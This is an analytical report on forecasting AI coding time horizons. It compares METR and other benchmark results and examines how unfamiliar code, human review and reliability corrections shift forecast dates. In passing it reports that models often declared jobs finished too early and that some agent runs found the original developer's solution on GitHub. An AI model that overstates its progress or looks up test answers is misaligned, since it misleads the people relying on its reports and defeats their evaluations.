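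The models had probably seen some of the original programs during training, so Epoch AI tested for memorisation. The models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it can't rule out that it contributed.

MirrorCode doesn't settle the disagreement about shift length, because its tasks closely match the commenter's example of divisible work. The AI system can consult the original program and rerun the visible tests at any time. Epoch AI also uses compaction, which replaces an agent's long history with a shorter version so that the agent can keep working past the limit on how much text the model can handle at once. This is similar to a handover between shifts. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and it must have depended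 on such handovers (own inference).

Models did far worse on a similar benchmark without visible tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could rebuild 200 programs from the documentation and an executable copy of each. The programs had a median length of 8,635 lines, and no model fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7, which nearly completed gotree, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

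Opus 4.7 also spent only $3.81 per program on average, about 1/66 of the cost of the gotree run (own arithmetic). The limits were six hours and 1,000 steps, but Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 calls to the model, so it usually stopped well before the step limit. Greenblatt noticed the same tendency to declare a job finished too early. Visible tests would have shown the model that it was not done, which may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

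Yang and colleagues also found that the models tended to put a program in a single file and write longer functions than people do. Such code can work, but the next worker has to read more of it before changing anything. On a longer project, this would raise the learning time h and make short shifts less efficient.

Hidden tests are sometimes less of an obstacle. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked models to build 186 complete software projects from a written specification alone, within four hours. The median original project has about 7,400 lines. Claude Opus 5 passed every hidden test on 67.7% of the tasks. Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler, did so on 22.6%.

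E2E-SWE's specifications probably explain much of the contrast with ProgramBench. Software engineers wrote them with AI help and revised them until they covered every behaviour the tests checked, whereas ProgramBench models had to discover much of the required behaviour by experimenting. ProgramBench also has a median of 770 tests per task, compared with 38 for E2E-SWE. Deciding exactly what the software should do is some of the hardest work to divide, and the specifications remove it. Success on E2E-SWE is therefore weak evidence about projects where nobody has made those decisions yet.

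### When agents share the work

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of splitting. A lead agent divided ProgramBench tasks among workers, each of which saw only its own subtask. Teams did better than single agents, but they cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer. When the lead waited for its workers, teams took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent. Human teams are supposed to shorten calendar time, so these results don't support using team time for AI systems on programs of this size.

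The benefit also depended on which work the lead gave to workers. When workers only explored the original program and planned, and the lead wrote and checked all the code, the team did as well as one whose workers also coded and checked, and cost half as much. Using more than four workers to write code brought no further improvement, because they spread the program over more files that the lead then had to fit together.

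By contrast, Samway and colleagues found that sharing the coding helped most on Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the layout of the program in advance. That fits Cotra's view that the effort of dividing a project cleanly is mostly the effort of planning the division. However, the version of Commit0 they used has only 16 tasks, and the models already solve most of it.

Teamwork helped most on the easier ProgramBench tasks, which seems to conflict with the idea that bigger jobs are easier to share. But an easier task isn't necessarily a smaller one, and most of these programs are less than a tenth as long as a large project, judging by Carlini's compiler. Running the same team on programs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lines, with equally detailed specifications, would show whether teamwork helps more on longer jobs.

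## Whether AI systems pay the same price for unfamiliar code

A job on an existing codebase takes one amount of time for someone who knows the code and another for someone who doesn't, and a forecaster has to choose which to use. The broken plotting step in METR's code took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractor 81 minutes. An AI system with a 50% horizon of 39 minutes should usually fix the step if difficulty for AI tracks the maintainer's time, and usually fail if difficulty tracks the contractor's.

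The better measure of human time for predicting which tasks AI systems will complete is the one that tracks their success rate more closely. If unfamiliar code hinders AI systems about as much as it hinders human newcomers, that measure is low-context time, and METR was right to time people new to the code.

Either way, comparing AI systems with employees requires high-context time, because an employee would otherwise do the work. On a five-minute job, the maintainers' average review time of 3.5 minutes would use up 70% of the time the AI system could save (own arithmetic), although easy issues took less time to review.

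### AI results on METR's own issues

Kwa and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, on the six tasks from METR's internal repository. Each model made at least five attempts per task, and maintainers scored the results on the same 0-to-1 scale they used for the contractors.

The table gives the average marks and the success rates predicted from o1's 39-minute horizon and each human time. The predictions assume a slope β of 1, which simplifies METR's success formula to h/(h + t) (own arithmetic).

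| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | o1 predicted from maintainer's time | o1 predicted from contractor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Issue 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Issue 9, second part | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Issue 11 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Issue 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | – |
| Issue 9, first part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | – |

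On the four tasks with times from both maintainers and contractors, o1 averaged 0.43. The maintainers' times predict an average of 0.83, and the contractors' times predict 0.31, which is closer (own arithmetic). Kwa and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone with little context.

o1's scores on individual tasks fit the predictions less well than its average score does. On issue 1 and the second part of issue 9, o1 did almost exactly as well as the maintainers' times predict. On issues 8 and 11 it scored zero, which is worse than either prediction. METR's curve describes an average over many tasks of similar length, some of which are always much harder for a model than others, so four tasks are too few to show which human time is right.

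The most striking failure is issue 11, a five-minute commenting task. The models never fully succeeded at it in 31 runs (Kwa and colleagues' text gives 30). One GPT-4o attempt apparently scored 0.25, though this is my inference from the average.

The contractors' questions about tools help explain this pattern. Contractors spent part of their time learning what DVC and bootstrapping were, which the models did not need to do. Issue 1 also came with an error message that named the missing file and the failed command. Issue 11 required a newcomer to work out what each file was for, which the contractor eventually managed but the models never did.

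Unfamiliar tools may therefore barely hinder AI systems, while an unfamiliar project may hinder them more than it does a person. A human newcomer usually takes longer but finishes, whereas these models often submitted something wrong. Low-context time can still predict the models' average success, but partly because two errors cancel out.

These models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current systems. Later studies cover parts of it.

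### Automated tests and human review

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared two ways of judging an AI agent's work on the 18 open-source issues that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not see the original developers' tests and passed them 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

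METR notes that the 38% success rate is close to what the model's one-hour horizon on the benchmark suggests. This matters for choosing which human time to use, because the 1.3 hours is how long maintainers took, while the benchmark times come from outsiders. The next table shows how often the model would have been expected to succeed if its success depended on a newcomer's time instead, using the formulas for the time needed to learn a codebase. It treats every issue as average in length and again assumes a slope of 1 (own arithmetic).

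| Human time used | Average issue | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's time | 78 minutes | 43% |
| Newcomer, fixed extra 80 minutes | 158 minutes | 28% |
| Newcomer, growing cost (a = 2/3) | 472 minutes | 11% |
| Newcomer, ten times the maintainer's time | 780 minutes | 7% |

When solutions are judged by the tests, the maintainers' times fit well and the two largest newcomer penalties fall outside the interval. Human review reverses this result. If the model had a 43% chance of producing a mergeable solution each time, the probability of 15 failures in a row would be less than one in a thousand, compared with about one in three if it had a 7% chance (own arithmetic).

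This weakens the conclusion from METR's internal issues. A program scored the tasks used to estimate the models' horizons, but maintainers marked the internal issues by hand. Stricter marking, rather than unfamiliar code, may therefore explain part of why the models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

The two repositories may also have been more familiar to the model than METR's code was. METR describes them as highly structured and well documented. Their code is public, so the model may have seen some of it in training. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub.

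METR's larger study from March 2026 also found that models did much better on automated tests than in human review. Maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR divided the approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for the maintainers' strictness with human-written fixes, but approval was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

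The original human fixes in this study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the issues in the August study, so the gap between test and review results isn't limited to large jobs.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error is 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR reasonably treats this as weak evidence.

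### How much of the failure is missing context

Reviewers in the March study gave one main reason for each rejection: the fix didn't work, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. None of these categories covers only rejections caused by missing context. Breaking other code seems closest, since a maintainer knows what depends on a function and a newcomer may not. Poor quality can include violating a project's conventions, which is a problem of missing context if only the maintainers know them, but much less so if the agent could have read them in a contributor guide.

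Missing information isn't the whole explanation. All five models worked on the same issues in the same repositories, so they had the same project information available. Yet GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality. These differences must come from how the models used the information or from how they write code.

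The August results support this. All four reviewed solutions that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had formatting or type errors, which standard tools can usually detect. In METR's judgment, avoiding these issues required no private knowledge. An agent could therefore have prevented many of them by checking the project's written rules and running its tools. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that passed the tests, a third of the time the original job took.

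An AI agent that doesn't look up available information can be as limited as one that doesn't have it. A good contractor might spend the first hour reading, but Kwa and colleagues describe agents that guessed at a programming interface and opened the guide to it only after an error, even though they knew the guide was on the same machine.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after review. METR therefore does not claim that the rejections show a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. Neither study had human newcomers attempt the same issues, so it's unclear whether maintainers would have rejected newcomers' first attempts less often than the agents'.

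### What the developer trials add about familiarity

METR's early-2025 trial provides indirect evidence from developers who knew their code very well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in repositories that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

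The slowdown would be expected if insiders are much faster than the outsiders on METR's chart. An AI system that can do a job that takes an outsider an hour may save an insider only a few minutes, less than it takes to give instructions and check the result. But the trial had no developers who were new to the code, and METR thinks the gap between automated scoring and real standards may explain some of the slowdown.

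METR's follow-up study came closer to a comparison by recruiting 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, whose projects included some that were smaller, newer and less mature. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). If long familiarity with a mature codebase were the main reason AI had not helped in the original study, the new group should have saved more time. It saved less by these estimates, but the intervals overlap widely.

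Even that comparison is doubtful because developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR considers the data a poor guide to the true effect.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the latest study, instead gave all participants the same job, speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A fixed task prevents participants from choosing work that suits AI, but it also takes them away from the projects they know. The pilot therefore measures progress between models and can't show how much familiarity matters.

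### Albanie's case for a sudden rise

If missing information is what holds AI systems back on real projects, supplying it should produce a sudden improvement. Samuel Albanie made this prediction in 2025, in his comment on METR's paper. His argument has five steps:

1. People gain a great deal from onboarding when a task depends on context, perhaps a tenfold increase in speed.
2. Models can read far faster than people, but nobody gives them what staff see, such as chat threads, emails, plans, meeting transcripts and the history of earlier work. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang".
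3. Once agents receive it, they will gain at least most of what staff gain from onboarding, and perhaps more. A person can't study 100 related repositories and 10,000 emails before starting, but a model might.
4. Many long and valuable tasks depend on context.
5. METR's trend comes from tasks that need little context, so it will be too conservative if longer tasks are to remain representative of real work.

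Albanie expected horizons to rise sharply at first and more smoothly later, as additional information became less useful. He thought companies had held back this information because it was in formats made for people and because sharing it created security risks. He expected the economic benefits to overcome both obstacles.

The last step is the weakest. Extra information can't help much on METR's benchmark, because its tasks were designed not to need any. Albanie accepts that his claim fails if the chart is only meant to forecast low-context tasks. On real projects, the possible gain also depends on the context multiplier, which probably falls as jobs get longer. An agent that knew everything the maintainer knew might treat issue 1 as a 5-minute job instead of an 81-minute one, a 16-fold gain. On a month-long job where insiders are twice as fast as newcomers, the same knowledge would only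 double the horizon (own arithmetic). Context could therefore matter in a larger share of long tasks but make less difference to each one.

Albanie also opened a prediction market on the next doubling time, and it resolved to "yes" after METR evaluated o3. That result supports his forecast that progress would speed up, but it does not show why. METR measured o3 on the same kind of low-context tasks as before, without giving it any company's emails or plans. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that growth has been faster since 2024 because developers had begun training models by trial and reward to carry out long sequences of actions.

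### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 essay by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, argues that companies can't simply give AI systems everything their staff know. Experienced workers may know that three earlier attempts to change a certain module all failed badly, or that another team would object to a particular design. They often use this knowledge without noticing, so they couldn't list it all. Writing it down also loses information about how important or risky each point is.

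This objection applies to only part of Albanie's argument. He includes meeting transcripts and terminal histories, which companies can record without asking anyone to explain what they know. According to the essay itself, agents might eventually read a company's whole internal history and infer many of the reasons behind its code. But reading quickly doesn't help a model with knowledge that leaves no record.

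Current models use requirements well when people write them down, as Claude Opus 5's results on E2E-SWE's detailed specifications show. Agents can also continue long projects from summaries of their own earlier work. Both findings support Albanie's view of what models can do with information, but neither involves a large existing codebase whose history only its staff know.

A direct test would hold the task fixed and change only the information the agent gets. *SWE-Time* (2026) does this with repository history. It tests 15 coding agents on the same cases while varying the evidence they get, including past code, the developer's intent and which parts of the code needed to change. Extending the design to emails and plans would test the rest of Albanie's claim.

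His predicted rise is most likely to appear first at AI companies, which can give their agents internal documents and have strong reasons to do so. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, success on its own research tasks doubled for those of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. If the slope is the same as in the calculations above, the horizon on these tasks doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months (own arithmetic). That is about as fast as METR's trend, so there is no sign that work inside the company is catching up with the benchmark.

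Naam is more pessimistic, finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two calculations use different success rates and periods, but neither shows growth faster than the trend. This counts against Albanie only to the extent that OpenAI's agents could already read most of what its researchers read.

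At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The coding tasks probably depend more on knowing an existing codebase, although they may simply be harder.

### How much the codebase matters to current agents

Public repositories provide broader evidence that agents' results depend on the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve. In the same repositories, this between-repository variation was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people, and rejections also tended to vary more for agents. If agents relied almost entirely on general skill, their results should vary less between projects than people's do.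 But the time to resolve a pull request includes waiting for a reviewer, and some projects may treat work by agents differently.

In a controlled experiment, poorly organised code made agents do more work but did not make them fail more often. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) used six pairs of codebases and 33 tasks. Agents finished equally often on the cleaner and messier versions, but on the cleaner ones they went back about a third less often to files they had already edited. This resembles the extra effort a human newcomer spends on unfamiliar code. A success rate alone would not show this difference, so a test of context should also record how many steps an agent takes.

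Code is evidently not easier for an AI agent to work with just because a similar system wrote it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested four leading agents on tasks that built on earlier changes. The agents solved up to 13.1% fewer tasks when another agent had written those changes than when a person had. Many standard measures of maintainability did not explain the difference.

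Some of the extra work appears only after a project has accepted the code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that lines written by agents survived about as long as lines written by people, but needed bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. People made more than half of those fixes. The agents also tended to work on code that agents had written earlier, in different parts of the codebase from people. If developers keep the parts that require the most context for themselves, agents' success on public projects will understate how much unfamiliar code hinders them.

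## What an adjustment does to a forecast date

Correcting for unfamiliar code delays the forecast for month-long software jobs by about two years on Newman's figures and by seven months on Greenblatt's. Both results come from the same formula. Dividing every horizon by a constant m leaves the doubling time unchanged, but the trend then has to make up a factor of m before it reaches the target:

delay = doubling time × log2(m)

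A factor of 2 costs one doubling, a factor of 4 costs two, and a factor of 10 costs 3.3.

### Newman's and Greenblatt's sums

Newman combined a factor of ten for unfamiliar code, from the middle of METR's range of 5 to 18, with a factor of five for requiring 80% success instead of 50%. Multiplied together, they give a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that delays the forecast date by 40 months.

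Context alone accounts for 3.3 of those doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months as the long-run doubling time but says it may have fallen to four months in 2024, which would shorten the delay.

Greenblatt thinks a job that takes an insider one month typically takes a newcomer two, so he adds one doubling. His upper figure for particularly tricky domains is six months, which adds 2.6 doublings. The table compares these corrections. Its figures are this report's own calculations, except for Newman's 40 months and Greenblatt's 7.

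| Correction | Factor | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, typical month-long job | 2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| METR's issues, low end | 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Greenblatt, hardest domains | 6 | 2.6 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Newman, context only | 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| METR's issues, high end | 18 | 4.2 | 17 months | 29 months |
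| Newman, context and reliability | 50 | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |

Greenblatt agreed that the reliability correction was needed. If his factor of two replaces Newman's ten, the combined factor falls from 50 to 10 and the delay shrinks from 40 months to 23 (my calculation).

Greenblatt's factor is the right one for forecasting when AI can do a month-long job, because it describes a job of that length. Newman's comes from fixes that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. Suppose the job takes an insider H hours and a newcomer L hours, and AI success depends on the newcomer's time. An uncorrected forecast gives the date when the AI's time horizon reaches H, but the job comes within range only when the horizon reaches L. The adjustment therefore delays the date by the horizon's doubling time multiplied by log2(L/H), where L/H is the context multiplier for the month-long job.

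If AI success depended on the insider's time instead, there might be no delay. METR's benchmark tasks need little context, so insiders and newcomers would take similar times on them, and the measured horizon would already be roughly right in insiders' hours.

### Constant factors and changes of pace

Kwa and colleagues compare an error in the horizon with an error in the doubling time. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years. A constant factor would have to shorten the starting horizon about 257-fold to cause the same delay (own arithmetic).

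This is why METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) treats the slope of the long-run trend as more important than any particular model's horizon. The slope is also easier to measure, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, and much of that error cancels when Kwa and colleagues compare models.

But the comparison was so lopsided partly because o1 was far from the target. Constant factors now matter almost as much as large changes in the doubling time, because Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, is only 3.8 doublings short of a working month. From there, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight adds 15 months to the forecast, and Newman's factor of ten adds 13 (own arithmetic).

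### A shrinking penalty also changes the slope

If the context multiplier is smaller for longer jobs, converting newcomers' hours to insiders' hours reduces short horizons by a larger factor than long ones, so progress looks faster when measured in insiders' hours.

METR's change of task suite had a similar effect, although for a different reason. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The old and new trends cover mostly the same models, but the new one is steeper because the revisions lowered the estimates for earlier models and raised those for recent ones.

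The January 2026 release gives o3 a horizon of 121 minutes and Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 222 days after OpenAI released o3, so the increase of 1.4 doublings implies a doubling time of 158 days. If unfamiliar code adds a fixed 80 minutes to every task, the average on METR's internal issues, the horizons in insiders' time are 41 and 240 minutes. The increase is then 2.5 doublings in the same 222 days, or one every 87 days (own arithmetic).

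The corrected horizons are lower but temporarily grow almost twice as fast. If newcomers need a fixed 80 extra minutes per task, the doubling time in insiders' hours equals the doubling time in newcomers' hours divided by the context multiplier. That multiplier is about 3 at o3's horizon and 1.3 at Opus 4.5's. Once the horizon reaches 20 hours, the 80 minutes is only 7% of it, and the doubling time in insiders' hours has risen back to 148 days. At a horizon of one working month, the two trend lines practically meet (own arithmetic).

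A forecaster who ignores this and extends the 87-day rate in a straight line from 240 minutes would wrongly conclude that the horizon reaches 167 hours in March 2027, ten months earlier than without any correction. The penalty for unfamiliar code delays the uncorrected date by only about two days, because the horizon has to reach 167 hours and 80 minutes in newcomers' time.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other formulas. The formula in which the extra time grows is the one that matches Greenblatt's estimate of two months for a one-month job. The dates use only these two models, so they illustrate the effect of each correction and are not forecasts (own arithmetic).

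| Effect of unfamiliar code | Opus 4.5's horizon in insiders' time | Doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 | One-month job, extending a straight line | One-month job, using newcomers' time for that job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 min | 158 days | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten times as long | 32 min | 158 days | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| Fixed 80 minutes | 240 min | 87 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
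| Growing cost (a = 2/3) | 45 min | 112 days | April 2028 | June 2028 |

The last column is the one to use because it keeps the trend in the hours METR recorded and converts only the target, so the temporary acceleration can't distort the result.

Adjusting for either a fixed or a growing cost overcorrects the benchmark, because its tasks need little context. The true drop in level and rise in growth should be smaller than the adjustment implies. The conversion is also unreliable for short horizons. The confidence interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, and subtracting 80 minutes from its lower end gives a negative horizon.

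The January values also predate METR's correction of a statistical mistake. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and o3 lost nothing, the 80-minute subtraction would still roughly halve the doubling time, from 205 days to 106 (own arithmetic).

The benchmark's task times do include a smaller fixed amount of time, which people spend reading instructions. If that were two minutes per task, subtracting it would barely change Opus 4.5's horizon but would cut the first GPT-4's from 3.5 minutes to 1.5. The doubling time between the two models would fall from 151 days to 128 (own arithmetic). Subtracting even a small fixed time can therefore steepen a trend that starts with very short tasks.

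METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite.

### A test on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated times for an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase, whereas METR timed people who were new to each task. If unfamiliar code slows people less on longer tasks, time horizons based on the annotators' estimates should start lower and double faster than those based on METR's times.

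They do: the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, against 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues also give horizons for six models, which show the gap closing:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 min | 0.83 min | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.56 min | 1.18 min | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 min | 5.96 min | 1.5 |
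| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.22 min | 5.91 min | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 28.98 min | 16.88 min | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.21 min | 51.21 min | 0.8 |

Kwa and colleagues attribute the faster trend to the annotators' low estimates for the easiest issues. Weak models mostly solve easy issues, so the low estimates shorten their horizons more than those of strong models. As a result, the trend starts too low and rises too steeply.

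METR's small re-timing exercise suggests that this could explain the whole difference. The annotators' figures for short and long issues, 3.9 and 120 minutes, are 4.9 doublings apart, but the contractors' average times, 32.9 and 131.6 minutes, are only two doublings apart. Rescaling the 70-day doubling time accordingly gives 173 days (own arithmetic), longer than the 143 days on METR's own tasks. The exercise covered only six issues, so it shows that the proposed cause is large enough but doesn't measure its size precisely.

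Unfamiliar code can't explain o1's ratio of 0.8 in the table, because someone who knows a codebase should not need longer than a newcomer. The SWE-bench issues must have been easier for o1 than METR's tasks with the same stated human time. One possible reason is that the issues and their fixes are public, so some may have been in its training data.

The two largest ratios are also doubtful. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 1106 have SWE-bench horizons of 50 and 71 seconds, but the shortest tasks count as 3.9 minutes long, so both horizons are extrapolated. Without these two models, growth still looks faster on SWE-bench. Between GPT-4o and o1, the horizon doubled 3.1 times on SWE-bench and 2.1 times on METR's tasks (own arithmetic).

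The result is evidence that the choice of human hours can change the slope as well as the level. It is weaker evidence about the effect of context, because annotators underestimating small jobs would produce the same pattern.

### Counting the same difficulty twice

Forecasters often want to correct for several differences between benchmarks and real work. Multiplying the corrections assumes they are independent, but many overlap.

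Newman's factor of five for reliability is the easiest to separate, although its size is now in doubt. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten (own arithmetic). A commenter on the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found the growing gap weird because the two horizons had previously moved together.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the fitted curve. The standard formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

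METR also fitted a version with the same slope for every model, which brings the ratio back to about five (own arithmetic). This version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, so five still seems a better correction than ten. Using ten would add one more doubling time to the delay.

Another correction is for how success is judged. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when automated tests judge its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. METR describes the test-based horizon as overstated roughly sevenfold. It considers the difference in horizon length robust, but the study can't show whether the doubling time also differs, because the 95% interval for that difference runs from −158 months to 2 months.

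Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features, such as unclear scoring, a changing environment and a need to seek out information. After they accounted for task length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. For a task with four more features than average, the success rate would fall from 50% to about 18%, as if the task were 4.7 times as long (own arithmetic, with a slope β of 1). Success rates on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar rates, so this correction also appears to affect the trend's level more than its slope.

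Multiplying 10 for context, 5 for reliability, 7 for review and 4.7 for messiness gives a factor of about 1,600. That equals 10.7 doublings, or more than six years at seven months per doubling. It would cut Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 26 seconds (own arithmetic), about the length of METR's single-step tasks. A horizon that short is hard to believe for a model that wrote a working C compiler, even with a person preparing the tests.

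The factors overlap in several ways:

- The eight-minute horizon under maintainer review uses SWE-bench's estimated hours, which already assume some familiarity with the code. Dividing it by ten for context corrects for part of that familiarity twice.
- Maintainers reject changes that break other code or ignore a project's conventions. Missing context can cause both problems.
- The messiness score counts the need to look for information and the lack of automatic scoring, so it overlaps with both context and review.
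- A demand for 80% success also includes tasks that a model never solves. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If missing information causes some of the consistent failures, correcting for context and reliability counts them twice.

Newman noticed part of the problem. A footnote to his essay says his context factor may already capture some of the benchmark's unrealistic simplicity.

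Measuring a horizon under several realistic conditions at once avoids having to multiply separate estimates of each condition's effect. As a rough example, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on METR's original suite and 8 minutes on SWE-bench issues under maintainer review, a ratio of 15. Multiplying separate factors of ten for context and seven for review would have given 70 (own arithmetic). The ratio of 15 is not a general correction, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways and the annotators did not assume a maintainer's full knowledge. But the gap between 15 and 70 suggests that multiplying separate factors can give a correction several times too large.

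Even the sevenfold correction for review may be too large for a project that lets an AI system revise its work after feedback, because the review study did not allow such revisions.

### Matching the adjustment to the question

A new, self-contained program needs no correction for unfamiliar code, because there is no existing code to learn. For a month-long project in an existing codebase, the multiplier for month-long jobs applies. Greenblatt's usual range of 2 to 4 adds one or two doublings, which take 4 to 8 months at the recent pace.

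The table shows the difference for jobs of several lengths. Each date is when the 50% horizon would reach the job's length if it doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 (this report's calculation).

| Insider's time | No correction | Growing cost (a = 2/3) | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | already reached | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| 40 hours | September 2026 | February 2027 | October 2027 |
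| 167 hours | May 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |

The uncertainty in the starting horizon affects every column but not the gaps between them. For a one-month job, the growing adjustment delays the date by four months and the constant factor of ten delays it by 13. Requiring 80% success would add about nine months to either delay.

The large multiplier applies when an AI system does a short task in place of an employee, but it corrects the value of the work more than the forecast date. The broken plotting step in METR's code took a contractor 81 minutes, which is 16 times the maintainer's time but still well within a 12-hour horizon. A forecaster estimating how much labour AI systems replace should count the maintainer's 5 minutes. Ten such fixes would take contractors more than 13 hours but save a maintainer at most 50 minutes, before subtracting any time spent on instructions and review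 (own arithmetic). METR gives a similar warning about longer tasks, saying that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

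## How published forecasts handle size and context

Forecasters can correct for large jobs and unfamiliar code at several points in the calculation. Newman lowers the measured horizon. This and his reliability correction together delay his forecast date by 40 months. Others raise the horizon that AI systems must reach, add months for specific abilities that AI systems lack, change the shape of the growth curve, or use separate horizons for different kinds of work.

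If horizons double at a steady pace, dividing the measured horizon by ten delays the forecast date exactly as much as multiplying the target by ten. If each doubling comes faster than the last, a factor of ten adds a much shorter delay, and the delay can depend on whether the forecaster applies the factor to the measured horizon or to the target.

### METR's one-month target

Kwa and colleagues account for context when they choose the target, 167 hours, and do not adjust the measured horizon or the trend for it. One of their two reasons for this target comes from Richard Ngo, who argued in 2023 that an AI system able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month per task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues note that Ngo's conclusion doesn't fully apply to their forecast, which covers only software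 and research tasks.

The other reason is that new hires begin to finish onboarding after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might acquire context as they do. If so, a forecaster would need no separate correction for unfamiliar code.

The horizon's weakness is that it comes from self-contained tasks. A system could write a month's worth of software from complete instructions and still be poor at finding out why a team avoids a certain design. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that most months-long jobs require collaboration, while the suite has no tasks requiring repeated exchanges with a person. He sees no right answer to whether a system with a three-year horizon could do someone's job independently or would need a manager's usual feedback.

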